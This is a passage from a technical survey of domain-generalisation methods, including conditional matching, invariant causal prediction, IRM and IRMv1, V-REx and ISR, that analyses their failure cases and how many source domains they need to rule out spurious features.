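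Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three sets of digit images whose label frequencies differ. Accuracy in the unlabelled domain rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy in the labelled domain kept improving. The decline is consistent with the theorem, though other differences between the datasets could also contribute.

In domain generalisation, the learner has labels from every source domain and can resample the data to give each class the same frequency everywhere. This removes the difference in class frequencies that the theorem depends on, but it doesn't help with a second example in the same paper, where the frequencies are already equal. In one domain the inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the upper half has label 1. In the other they lie between 1 and 2, and the lower half has label 1. The rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" makes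 no errors. If a representation shifts both sets of inputs onto the interval from 0 to 1, their distributions become identical, but every point has opposite labels in the two domains. The error rates of any classifier that uses the shifted inputs therefore add up to 100% across the two domains. The training loss excludes this representation if both domains have labels, but it can't do so for a target domain that the learner has never seen.

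### The distribution within each class

Different label frequencies matter less if the learner matches the representation separately for each class. The requirement is then that $P^e(\Phi(X) \mid Y=y)$ is the same in every source domain for each label $y$. C-DANN, the conditional version of DANN, pursues this by adversarial training. With one domain classifier $d_y$ per class, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\max_{\{d_y\}}\;\sum_{e}\Big(R^e(w\circ\Phi)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{y}\mathbb{E}^e\big[\ell_d\big(d_y(\Phi(X)),\,e\big)\,\big|\,Y=y\big]\Big).$$

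Conditional matching works on ColoredMNIST. Among images with the same label, the mix of colours differs between the source domains, so colour helps identify the domain and training removes colour from the representation. Shapes have the same distribution within each class across domains, so the representation keeps them. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that it could in principle solve this problem as well as their own method does.

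Conditional matching succeeds partly because both domains contain the same mix of digits. Suppose digits 5 to 9 made up half the images in one domain and 80% in the other, with a quarter of the labels still flipped. A digit from 5 to 9 would have label 1 with probability 75% in both domains, so shape would be invariant. But among the images with label 1, the share showing digits 5 to 9 would be 75% in one domain and 92% in the other. Conditional matching would therefore reject shape. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general version for noisy labels and inputs with finitely many values. If only the mix of inputs varies, then for almost every pair of domains, conditional matching excludes every useful representation that gives an invariant predictor.

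In the regression, a learner that applied the analogous requirement, matching distributions for each value of $Y$, would wrongly keep the effect (the gauge) and discard the cause. Given $Y$, the cause has mean $Y/2$ and variance $\sigma^2/2$, which is 5 in one domain and 10 in the other. The effect has mean $Y$ and variance 1 in both.

Keeping the gauge would be right if gauges never broke. Similarly, in the pneumonia example, if only the prevalence of the disease changes, conditional matching keeps the cough, which is a useful symptom. In Arjovsky and colleagues' problem, the way $Y$ produces $X_2$ may change in the target domain, and a developer can't learn this from the two source domains. To choose between the requirements, the developer has to judge which part of the data-generating process will stay the same.

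### The best prediction given the representation

The third requirement applies to the relation that prediction depends on, from the representation to the label. Statisticians used it first to look for causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider a list of measured variables and ask which of them directly affect $Y$. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests each subset $S$ of the variables. A subset passes if there are fixed weights $\gamma$, zero outside $S$, such that in every domain

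$$Y^e = X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X^e_S, \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F,$$

with the same noise distribution $F$ everywhere. In a linear causal model, the full set of direct causes passes as long as no domain interferes with $Y$ itself. Other subsets may pass too, so the method reports only the variables that all passing subsets share:

$$S(\mathcal{E}) = \bigcap_{S \text{ passes}} S.$$

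Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied much more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so its distribution was not invariant. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene, which makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first gene's activity. The method is conservative by design, and it reports no causes if the domains are all identical, because even the empty subset then passes the test.

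This caution is a drawback in the regression, where no subset passes. The cause has the right weight in both domains, but the noise around the prediction has variance 10 in one and 20 in the other, which violates the condition on $F$. The method also needs variables that could plausibly be causes, which individual pixels are not. The number of subsets doubles with each variable, so twenty variables give more than a million.

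IRM drops the condition on the noise and learns the variables instead of taking them from a list. It looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every source domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every source domain } e.$$

With squared loss or the usual classification loss, the constraint means that $\mathbb{E}^e[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h]$ is the same in all source domains for every value $h$ that occurs in them. The cause, $X_1$, satisfies this because the average of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $X_1$ whatever the noise. A representation that is always zero also satisfies it, because $Y$ averages zero in both domains. IRM selects the cause because its losses in the two domains are 10 and 20, compared with 20 and 40 for the zero representation.

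### From IRM to IRMv1

The IRM problem is hard to solve as stated because checking the constraint for a single representation requires training an optimal classifier in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that gradient descent can minimise.

The obvious penalty, the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each domain, behaves badly in the regression. Let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$ and let $w = (1, 0)$, so the classifier uses only the cause. At $c = 0$ the effect is gone and the penalty is zero. At $c = 0.01$ the best classifier for $\sigma^2 = 10$ gives the effect a weight of about 91 to make up for its small scale, so the penalty is over 8,000. Gradient descent therefore has no slope to follow towards the solution at $c = 0$.

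The large weight comes from inverting a matrix in the least-squares formula. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore measure how far $w$ is from satisfying the least-squares equations before the inversion:

$$\big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}^e[\Phi(X)\Phi(X)^\top]\,w - \mathbb{E}^e[\Phi(X)\,Y] \,\big\rVert^2.$$

In the same example, this equals $c^2\sigma^4$, which is $100c^2$ in one domain and $400c^2$ in the other. Both functions are smooth and have their minimum at $c=0$.

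There is still a loophole. Dividing the representation by 1,000 and multiplying the classifier by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but divides this penalty by a million. The remedy is to fix the classifier and train only the representation. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that fixing it at the single number 1 loses no invariant predictors. $\Phi$ then outputs the prediction itself, and the penalty becomes, up to a constant factor, the squared derivative of the loss with respect to this number. The derivative also exists for other loss functions, which gives IRMv1:

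$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e}\Big(R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big).$$

The derivative shows whether scaling all the predictions in a domain slightly up or down would reduce the loss there. For the pooled regression, with weights 1/16 and 15/16, it is 0.59 when $\sigma^2=10$ and −0.59 when $\sigma^2=20$, so the predictions are a little too large in the first domain and a little too small in the second. ERM allows this because the two derivatives cancel in the pooled loss, whereas IRMv1 squares them before adding. For the regression on the cause alone, both derivatives are zero.

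The penalty needs a large weight to affect the choice between predictors. The losses add up to 30 for the predictor that uses the cause and to 1.9 for the pooled regression, so the objective is lower for the causal predictor only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 41. Arjovsky and colleagues' sample program gives the penalty 100,000 times the weight of the loss. A training step in that program goes as follows.

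1. For each domain, shuffle the examples, compute the predictions $\Phi(x)$, multiply them by $w = 1$ and compute the loss on each example.
2. Split the examples into two halves and compute the derivative of the average loss with respect to $w$ in each half. Call the results $g_1$ and $g_2$.
3. Use the product $g_1 g_2$ as the domain's penalty. Squaring a single noisy estimate would on average give too large a value, and the product of two independent ones does not.
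4. Add up the losses and penalties of all domains, with their weights, and change $\Phi$ to reduce the total. Leave $w$ at 1.

On ColoredMNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues report these average accuracies over ten runs:

| | Source domains | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM (trained with IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

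IRM closes most of the gap to the network trained without colour, using only two source domains. However, the comparison favours IRM because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, Arjovsky and colleagues used accuracy in the target domain to help choose its training settings. A learner would not have that information in practice. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared loss and many random settings. IRMv1 usually had a much lower loss than ERM in the target domain. But when they picked the settings that did best on the IRMv1 objective in the source domains, the network did notably worse in the target domain than a predictor that always outputs zero.

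### The loss

The fourth approach compares only losses and doesn't examine the representation. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) starts from the idea that differences between source domains may continue, and grow, in the target domain. In ColoredMNIST, a rule based on colour has an error rate of 10% in one source domain and 20% in the other, while a rule based on shape has 25% in both. The colour rule therefore has the lower worst-case error across the source domains. But if the shift from the first source domain to the second is repeated between the second and the target, the colour rule's error rises to 30% in the target domain, while the shape rule's stays at 25%.

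The paper turns this into an objective by taking the worst case over weighted sums of the source losses, where the weights add up to 1 but some may be negative. The 30% comes from weights of 2 and −1. The simpler version that the paper recommends, V-REx, penalises the variance of the losses:

$$\min_f\;\sum_{e} R^e(f) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R^e(f)\}_e\big).$$

V-REx scored 71.5% on the ColoredMNIST source domains and 68.7% on the target, about the same as IRM. It used settings from the IRM experiment, so the same reservation applies. Minimising the worst source loss without extrapolating gave 88.9% on the source domains and 22.3% on the target, which is consistent with the calculation for the colour rule.

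Equal losses are a good sign of invariance only if the best achievable loss is the same in every domain. In the regression it isn't. The predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ has the loss

$$\sigma^2\big((1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\big) + b^2,$$

which is equal in the two domains only if $a=0$ and $b=1$. That predictor copies the gauge, and its loss is exactly 1 in both. The cause alone has losses of 10 and 20, so V-REx penalises it heavily for noise that no predictor could remove. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports the same weakness in its experiments: V-REx does poorly, and IRM well, when the noise in the label differs between domains.

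V-REx does better than IRM when the mix of inputs also changes. The paper tested both on versions of ColoredMNIST in which the source domains also differed in how often each class, digit or shade of colour appeared, and V-REx was more accurate in every version. Neither method was reliable when the imbalance was severe. None of 340 random settings brought IRM above chance, and only 2% to 24% of them did so for V-REx.

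IRM can also fail because it does not account for how the loss varies between domains. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of domains with two features that are both invariant under IRM's definition. A predictor that uses the first feature has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, while one that uses the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ differs between domains. If $\theta$ is negative in every source domain, IRM selects the second predictor, which then has the higher loss wherever $\theta$ is positive. The difference is small in this example, but it shows that finding the invariant features does not guarantee the lowest worst-case loss.

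### Where IRMv1 fails with any number of domains

IRMv1 can fail even when the source domains contain all the information it needs. Kamath and colleagues show this with their two-bit version of ColoredMNIST. The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The shape bit differs from the label 10% of the time in every domain. The colour bit differs from the label at a rate $p_e$ of 20% in one source domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the target domain.

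Any two domains with different values of $p_e$ are enough to determine all the invariant predictors. There are only two: the one that always outputs zero, and the one that outputs 0.8 or −0.8 according to shape. IRM in its original form chooses the latter. IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ chooses something else:

| | Output if shape and colour are both +1 | Output if shape is +1 and colour is −1 | Loss at $p_e=20\%$ | Loss at $p_e=25\%$ | Loss at $p_e=90\%$ |
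|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The other two inputs give the same outputs with the opposite sign, and the loss is half the squared error. IRMv1 depends on colour even more than ERM does, and raising $\lambda$ increases this dependence.

This happens because the simplification fixed the classifier at a single number, so the penalty tests only whether multiplying all the outputs by a common factor would reduce the loss. When shape and colour are both $+1$, the true average of the label is 0.95 in one source domain and 0.93 in the other, so an output of 0.96 is too high. When shape is $+1$ and colour is $-1$, the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so an output of 0.29 is too low. The two errors cancel exactly in each domain, so no common factor reduces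 the loss. A flexible classifier on top of the representation could correct each output separately, so the original IRM constraint would detect the problem.

More domains do not remove this solution. Let $a$ be the output when both bits are $+1$, and $b$ the output when only shape is. The IRMv1 penalty is zero if

$$a^2(0.9 - 0.8\,p_e) + b^2(0.1 + 0.8\,p_e) = a(0.9 - p_e) + b(p_e - 0.1).$$

Both sides of the equation are linear in $p_e$, so values of $a$ and $b$ that satisfy it for two domains satisfy it for every domain of this kind. Extra domains can only change which solution has the lowest total loss. Kamath and colleagues find that IRMv1 chooses the same solution no matter how many source domains with $p_e$ below 28% are added. It switches to the invariant predictor only if the average $p_e$ over the source domains is between about 29% and 71%.

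All three predictors in the table follow shape when the bits conflict, so each is right 90% of the time, even in the target domain. The failure is in their predicted probabilities, which matter to a doctor who acts on them but not to someone who only needs the more likely class. The failure was also milder when Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these disagreement rates. IRMv1 did about as well as ERM in the target domain, not worse, though it had done much better than ERM on the original ColoredMNIST.

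Limited data creates another difficulty, unrelated to the number of domains. In a random sample, the observed disagreement rates differ slightly from the true ones. To imitate this sampling error, Kamath and colleagues took three domains in which shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time and changed the rates by half a percentage point or less. When they enforced the penalty exactly, the only remaining solution was the predictor that always outputs zero. A learner with real data must therefore tolerate small violations.

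### When IRM has an advantage over ERM

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a version of IRMv1 that allows such violations as long as the average penalty is at most $\epsilon$. How it compares with ERM depends on why the domains differ.

Suppose only the mix of inputs changes, and the relation between the whole input and the label stays the same. This case is known as covariate shift. ERM and IRM then approach the same predictor as the data grow, and it is the right one, provided that the source domains cover all the possible inputs and that the set of candidate predictors includes it. To get within $\nu$ of the lowest possible loss with probability $1-\delta$, when choosing among $|H|$ candidates, ERM needs at most

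$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

examples, where $L$ is the largest possible loss. For a large set of candidates, the formula for IRM is the same with a 4 in place of the 2. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 4% more data. These are upper limits, so they do not show that either method actually needs fewer examples.

If instead the input contains an effect of the label, like the gauge, or a feature that shares a hidden cause with the label, ERM approaches the wrong predictor, and no amount of data from the same domains corrects it. For linear and polynomial models with enough sufficiently varied source domains, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM gets within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right predictor. The number of examples that guarantees this grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the guaranteed distance takes sixteen times as much data.

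The experiments compared IRM and ERM on four versions of ColoredMNIST, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. Under covariate shift, neither method was consistently better. In the other three versions, IRM made fewer errors in the target domain at every sample size, though the size of its advantage varied. When a hidden common cause linked colour to the label, IRM was wrong 45% of the time and ERM 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

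Many image datasets are closer to covariate shift than to ColoredMNIST. If people label photographs by looking at the animal, the photograph determines the label in every country. ERM would then find the right predictor given unlimited data covering every kind of scene, but real networks trained on limited data often learn the landscape instead. IRMv1 does little to prevent this. Suppose a network uses grass to recognise most of the cows and memorises the exceptions until every training example has a margin of 10. With the logistic loss, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is then about 0.0005 in every domain, and its square is close to zero. The losses are also nearly equal across domains, so the V-REx penalty is close to zero too. Both penalties depend on training errors that differ between domains, so they have little effect once the network has memorised its training data.

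## How many domains are needed to rule out spurious features

With too few source domains, a learner may choose spurious features even if it has unlimited data from each domain and enforces IRM's original constraint exactly, which rules out problems from memorisation and from the approximations in IRMv1. This can happen because some combinations of spurious features satisfy the constraint. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data from the source domains would single out the invariant features.

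The case for comparing domains rests on four premises:

1. Some features have the same relation to the label in every domain where the model has to work.
2. The relation between the spurious features and the label differs between domains.
3. With unlimited data, the learner can detect any such difference between source domains and reject a representation that shows it.
4. Each further source domain is another test, and with enough tests no combination of spurious features passes them all.

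If all four premises hold, whatever passes the tests is invariant in every domain. The number of domains matters for the last premise. The learner cannot distinguish a combination of spurious features that passes every test from an invariant feature. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) calls such combinations "spurious invariant features", meaning features that are invariant across the source domains but not in an unseen one.

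### Choosing from a list of variables

The argument is strongest when the learner only has to choose from a list of measured variables, as in invariant causal prediction. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, works out which sets of variables pass. If no domain changes how the label arises from its direct causes, and two further conditions hold, a set passes if and only if it contains all the label's direct causes and none of its direct or indirect effects. Several sets can pass, since adding an irrelevant variable does no harm, but the set of direct causes is the smallest.

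One condition is that any set of features containing an effect of the label must have a different relation to the label in at least two source domains. For example, if a gauge measures the label and works in every source domain, a predictor that relies on it can pass the test and then fail in a target domain where the gauge is broken. The other condition concerns sets that leave out a cause of the label. Suppose a crop's yield depends on rain and soil, and every source farm has the same mix of soils. Rain alone then predicts yield equally well on all of them, so it passes the test, but the prediction fails on a farm with different soil. Source domains therefore have to vary the causes of the label as well as the spurious features. Patel shows in simulations that either condition can fail while the other holds.

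*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) simulates two-variable problems in which two sets of variables are invariant across two domains, but only one remains invariant when a third domain is added. In one of these problems, the remaining set contains both variables, so the third domain ruled out the other set for omitting a variable rather than for including a spurious one.

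Neither of Patel's conditions specifies a number of domains. Two domains can be enough if they differ in all the necessary ways and no differences happen to cancel. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) likewise has to assume that spurious predictors never compensate exactly for missing invariant ones. Such a coincidence is unlikely for a short list of variables, but a neural network builds its own features from the input, and training can adjust the weights in a combination of features until the differences between domains cancel.

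### The general-position condition

Arjovsky and colleagues give a condition that excludes such cancellations for linear representations. Let the input have $d$ dimensions and let the representation keep $r$ independent combinations of them. The label is a fixed linear function of some hidden invariant features plus noise $\epsilon^e$. The source domains are in "linear general position" of degree $r$ if there are more than

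$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

of them and if, for every vector $x$ other than zero,

$$\dim \operatorname{span}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[X^e X^{e\top}\big]\,x - \mathbb{E}\big[X^e\epsilon^e\big]\Big\}_{e} > d - r.$$

Suppose a linear predictor's weights differ from those of the invariant predictor by $x$. Up to a constant factor, the expression in braces is the gradient of its squared loss in domain $e$ with respect to its weights. If the classifier is optimal on its representation in every source domain, no change along the $r$ directions that the representation keeps can lower the loss. All the gradients must therefore lie in the other $d-r$ dimensions. General position requires them to span more than $d-r$ dimensions for every predictor except the invariant one, so no other predictor can meet this condition. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that invariance across the source domains then implies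 invariance across all domains.

Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, given enough domains, almost every choice of distributions satisfies the requirement on the gradients. But many domains can be needed. For images of 28 by 28 pixels and a representation with ten features, the formula gives 853 domains. A representation that keeps more features needs fewer, but with a hundred features the number is still 692. They call the result pessimistic.

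The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the regression with one cause and one effect, the formula requires more than three domains, but two are enough because the only linear predictors that satisfy IRM's constraint in both are the cause alone and the constant zero. Arjovsky and colleagues also simulated a larger version with ten causes and ten effects, for which the formula requires thirteen domains. They used three source domains that differed in their noise levels, and IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately than ERM in every variant, usually by orders of magnitude. They suspect that in such problems a representation must extract the causes to match across even two domains, but they leave open which problems have this property.

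### A spurious combination that passes in two domains

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that some problems really do need many domains. In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, with the same probabilities in every domain. Given the label, the features have normal distributions:

$$z_c \sim N(y\,\mu_c,\;\sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\,\mu_e,\;\sigma_e^2 I).$$

The invariant features $z_c$ have the same distribution within each class in every domain. The mean and variance of the spurious features $z_e$ depend on the domain. The learner receives only an input $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, which mixes the two kinds of features without losing information.

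For a small example, let the two labels be equally likely and all variances be 1. There is one invariant feature, with mean 1 for label $+1$ and mean −1 for label $-1$, and there are two spurious features. In source domain A their means are 2 and 1 for label $+1$, and in source domain B they are 1 and 2. For label $-1$ all the signs are reversed. The learner can add the spurious features together and divide by $\sqrt 2$ to keep the variance at 1:

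| | Spurious means for label +1 | Mean of the normalised sum | Accuracy of the sum | Accuracy of the invariant feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source domain A | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 98% | 84% |
| Source domain B | (1, 2) | 2.12 | 98% | 84% |
| Target domain, A reversed | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | 2% | 84% |
| Possible third source domain | (2, −1) | 0.71 | 76% | 84% |

Within each class, the sum has exactly the same distribution in A and B, so it passes any test of invariance that compares these two domains. It also predicts the label much better than the invariant feature. IRM therefore keeps both the sum and the invariant feature, and its predictor is right 99% of the time in the source domains and 7% of the time in the reversed domain. Ordinary training learns the same predictor, so knowing which domain each example came from makes no difference here. The two source domains are mirror images of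 each other, so with equal amounts of data from each, the best linear predictor gives both spurious features the same weight.

Two domains would have been enough if the learner could only choose among the three original features, because each spurious feature has mean 2 in one domain and 1 in the other, and the best weights for using them together also differ between the domains. Two domains are not enough here because the learner can also combine the features into new ones.

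The third source domain in the table removes this freedom. A combination with weights $b_1$ and $b_2$ has the same mean in all three domains only if

$$2b_1 + b_2 \;=\; b_1 + 2b_2 \;=\; 2b_1 - b_2,$$

and the only solution is $b_1 = b_2 = 0$. The sign of the sum is still the best guess that the sum allows in the third domain, where it is right 76% of the time. What changes is the appropriate confidence. An increase of one unit in the sum should raise the log-odds of label $+1$ by 4.24 in A and B but by only 1.41 in the third domain. IRM detects this because the usual classification loss judges probabilities. A loss that only counted errors would not.

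A third domain with means 3 and 0 would have been useless, since those also add up to 3. The new pair of means must not lie on the line through the old pairs, which is the general position condition in this example.

### The threshold for linear predictors

Rosenfeld and colleagues generalise this to $E$ source domains and $d_e$ spurious dimensions, for a linear $f$ and linear predictors. If $E > d_e$, then apart from degenerate cases, any representation that satisfies IRM's constraint with a nonzero classifier ignores the spurious features. If $E \le d_e$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint but depends on $d_e + 1 - E$ spurious directions. Its loss and error rate are lower than those of the best invariant predictor. Since IRM minimises loss subject to this constraint, its solution uses spurious features.

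The proof looks for weights $p$ that satisfy

$$p^\top \mu_e = c\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{in every source domain.}$$

For any fixed $c$, this gives one equation per domain in $d_e$ unknowns, so there is a solution as long as the domains do not outnumber the spurious dimensions. The best classifier for a feature depends on its mean divided by its variance, and for $p^\top z_e$ this ratio is the same in every source domain. With 100 spurious dimensions and ten source domains, the solutions form a 91-dimensional space when $c$ is allowed to vary. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the class frequencies, a predictor using only spurious features beats the best invariant predictor in any source domain where the spurious combination separates the classes better than the invariant features do. In the small example, this happens in both source domains.

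Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold on data generated from the model itself, with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features alone allowed an accuracy of 71.9%, whereas the spurious features allowed 99.8% as long as their means did not reverse. With up to six training domains, IRM did about as well as ERM on new domains of the same kind and about as badly when the spurious means were reversed. With more than six, it came close to the best invariant predictor. With exactly six, it occasionally found the invariant solution, perhaps because the misleading solution is then a single point that training can miss. Training was also unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution until the researchers carefully tuned the penalty weight and the learning rate, so having enough domains did not guarantee success.

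The result assumes that the means of the spurious features can point in any direction and that the learner compares only the best classifier for each representation, so it doesn't show that every problem needs more domains than spurious dimensions. Both assumptions matter for the methods that need fewer domains.

### Nonlinear predictors

Each source domain restricts what a linear predictor does everywhere, since the same weights apply to all inputs. But a nonlinear network can follow one rule near the training data and another far away. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this to construct a predictor that appears invariant in the source domains and behaves like ERM in domains far from them.

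The predictor is built from balls in the space of spurious features, one around the mean of each class in each source domain. The representation contains only the invariant features inside the balls and all features outside them, where the classifier uses the ERM weights. In high dimensions, the use of spurious features outside the balls is hard to detect during training, because nearly all examples lie at about the same distance from their mean. With 100 spurious dimensions and unit variances, a typical example is about 10 units away, and at most four in a million are more than 14.2 units away. If the balls have that radius, the predictor ignores spurious features on practically all the training data. The IRM penalty is then tiny, and the loss is slightly lower than that of the invariant predictor because of the few examples outside the balls.

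If a target domain's class means are 20 units from every source mean, its examples are typically about 22 units from the source means, so nearly all fall outside the balls and the predictor treats them as ERM would. If the target means also point strongly enough against the source means, the theorem gives an error rate of about 97.5% or more. This failure requires inputs unlike any in the source domains, so an exact mirror image of a source domain does not cause it. The mirror image's examples fall inside balls that belong to the opposite class, where the predictor ignores spurious features.

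The theorem covers only the version of IRM with a penalty. The bad predictor violates the exact constraint, but by so little that detecting the violation would take exponentially many examples. The theorem also proves only that this predictor exists, not that gradient descent finds it. A real network may well keep ignoring the background when it encounters new backgrounds, since there is no particular reason for its rule to change outside the training data. The construction also does not apply to ColoredMNIST, because the target domain there has the same kinds of red and green digits as the source domains, only in different proportions.

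Still, the theorem undermines the intuition behind the linear results, that each new domain removes one degree of freedom from a network. Arjovsky and colleagues had tried to formulate a nonlinear general-position condition and could not prove that it usually holds. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) give a different sufficient condition in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, assuming that the causal factors behind an image determine the probability of its label. If the source domains together cover every combination of causal and spurious factors, then a predictor that is optimal in each of them is optimal everywhere. However, Vuong and colleagues point out that a developer with a few domains cannot check this condition, because the data don't show which kinds of background are missing. The number of domains doesn't determine coverage either, since one large and varied domain might achieve it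 when fifty similar ones might not. Where the domains do cover everything, Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM to work as well as IRM.

### Using the distribution within each class

IRM compares only each domain's best classifier, but in the linear model the invariant features also have the same distribution within each class in every domain. A method that uses this fact can do better. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) presents a family of simple algorithms based on it. ISR-Mean works as follows.

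1. In each source domain, compute the average input for one class.
2. Subtract the overall average of these vectors. The remaining differences can only come from spurious features.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the averages differ, and project the data onto the space perpendicular to them.
4. Train an ordinary linear classifier on the projected data.

In the small example, the averages for label $+1$ are $(1,2,1)$, $(1,1,2)$ and $(1,2,-1)$, with the invariant feature listed first. They differ in both spurious directions, so ISR-Mean keeps only the invariant feature. With only domains A and B, the averages differ only along $(0,1,-1)$, so ISR-Mean would also keep the sum of the spurious features. It therefore needs as many domains as IRM, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. But it finds the answer directly, whereas IRM has to solve a difficult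 optimisation problem.

A second algorithm, ISR-Cov, needs only two domains however many spurious dimensions there are. It compares the two domains' covariance matrices within a class. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the invariant features contribute the same amount to both matrices, so if the spurious variance differs between the domains, the difference between the matrices reveals every spurious direction. Suppose that the spurious features in domain B have variance 2 instead of 1. IRM can still use the second spurious feature, which now has mean 1 and variance 1 in A, and mean 2 and variance 2 in B. The ratio of mean to variance is the same, so the same classifier is optimal in both domains. ISR-Cov rejects the feature because its variance has changed. In the original example, where all variances are 1, the covariance matrices are identical, so ISR-Cov can't identify the spurious features.

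More classes can also substitute for domains. With $k$ classes, each class has its own means, and Wang and colleagues prove that $\lceil d_s/k\rceil + 1$ domains are enough for $d_s$ spurious dimensions. For 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes, that is 11 domains instead of 101. This reduction depends on the spurious means of different classes moving in different directions. In the two-class example, the means for label $-1$ mirror those for label $+1$, so the second class adds no information.

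Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, let the spurious features vary across domains in more ways. They assume that the covariance of these features within a class has a random component drawn separately for each domain, so the correlations between the features differ across domains as well as their variances. Under this assumption, the number of domains their algorithm needs grows only logarithmically with $d_s$.

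Matching the covariances of $k$ features across domains gives about $k^2$ equations per domain, and choosing $k$ combinations of $d$ inputs involves $kd$ weights, so it takes roughly $d/k$ domains to rule out misleading choices. Going straight from a thousand dimensions to a few would need hundreds of domains, but going from a thousand to five hundred needs only a handful. The algorithm therefore repeatedly finds the largest set of combinations whose covariances match across a small group of domains, discards the rest, and continues with a fresh group. A spurious combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next. Each round at least halves the number of spurious dimensions, so about ten rounds are enough for a thousand.

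Chen and colleagues also prove that IRM cannot exploit this extra variation, because with $d_s$ domains or fewer it still has a solution that uses only spurious features. In their experiment with three invariant and 32 spurious features, the new algorithm was the most accurate for a given number of source domains between three and fifteen. They also used images of digits with an added row of 28 noise pixels, whose covariance depended on the digit and the domain. Here they tested versions of CORAL instead, because the unsupervised matching stage would not have extracted features that help to recognise digits. Matching distributions at several layers of the network worked better than matching only at the last.

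These reductions in the number of domains all require invariant features to have the same distribution within each class across domains. Conditional matching makes the same assumption, which fails when, for example, the mix of inputs within a class differs between domains. The algorithms are also linear, so Wang and colleagues apply theirs to the features of an already trained network. They report that this raised worst-case accuracy on two image datasets, a text dataset and a tabular dataset. The theorems do not guarantee these gains, because the network's earlier training determines which features are available.

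### When the invariant features determine the label

In the small example, the spurious features could lower the loss because the invariant feature left a good deal of uncertainty about the label. A cow's body leaves almost no uncertainty about the label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, believe that most datasets labelled by people are like the cow example, and they show that even infinitely many domains may not help IRM in such cases.

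Let the animal be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and let the background be 1 for grass and 0 for sand. A classifier gives the animal weight 1 and the background weight 0.5, and predicts "cow" if the total is at least 0.75. It is right for all four combinations, so if the loss counts errors, it is optimal in every source domain, whatever the share of cows on grass. IRM therefore does not rule it out. But in a new domain where the background is −1, which is outside the range of the source domains, a cow scores 0.5 and the classifier predicts "camel".

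Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM both work if the source domains cover the joint range of the invariant and spurious features, and both fail if the spurious features can take values outside their source range. If the invariant features can also take values outside theirs, no algorithm can guarantee success, because many decision boundaries fit the source data equally well but classify points outside its range differently.

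One remedy for spurious features that fall outside the range seen in the source domains is an information bottleneck, which penalises the amount of information in the representation. Both the animal alone and the animal with its background allow perfect classification in the source domains, but the animal alone takes fewer bits to describe, so the penalty favours it. In practice, the method penalises the variance of the network's output. On a linear test problem with fully informative invariant features and three source domains, ERM was wrong 42% of the time and IRM 45%, while ERM with the penalty made almost no errors. With six domains, the error rates without the penalty were still 37% for ERM and 46% for IRM.

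The penalty is a poor substitute for more domains when the invariant features are only partly informative. On one such test problem, every method was wrong about half the time with three source domains. With six, the error rate fell to 14% for IRM and 19% for IRM with the penalty, compared with 33% for ERM. Ahuja and colleagues' guarantee for such regression problems still requires more than $2d$ domains. A bottleneck can even remove the right features. This can happen when the label depends on two invariant bits together, but a single spurious bit predicts it slightly better in the source domains and incurs a smaller penalty.

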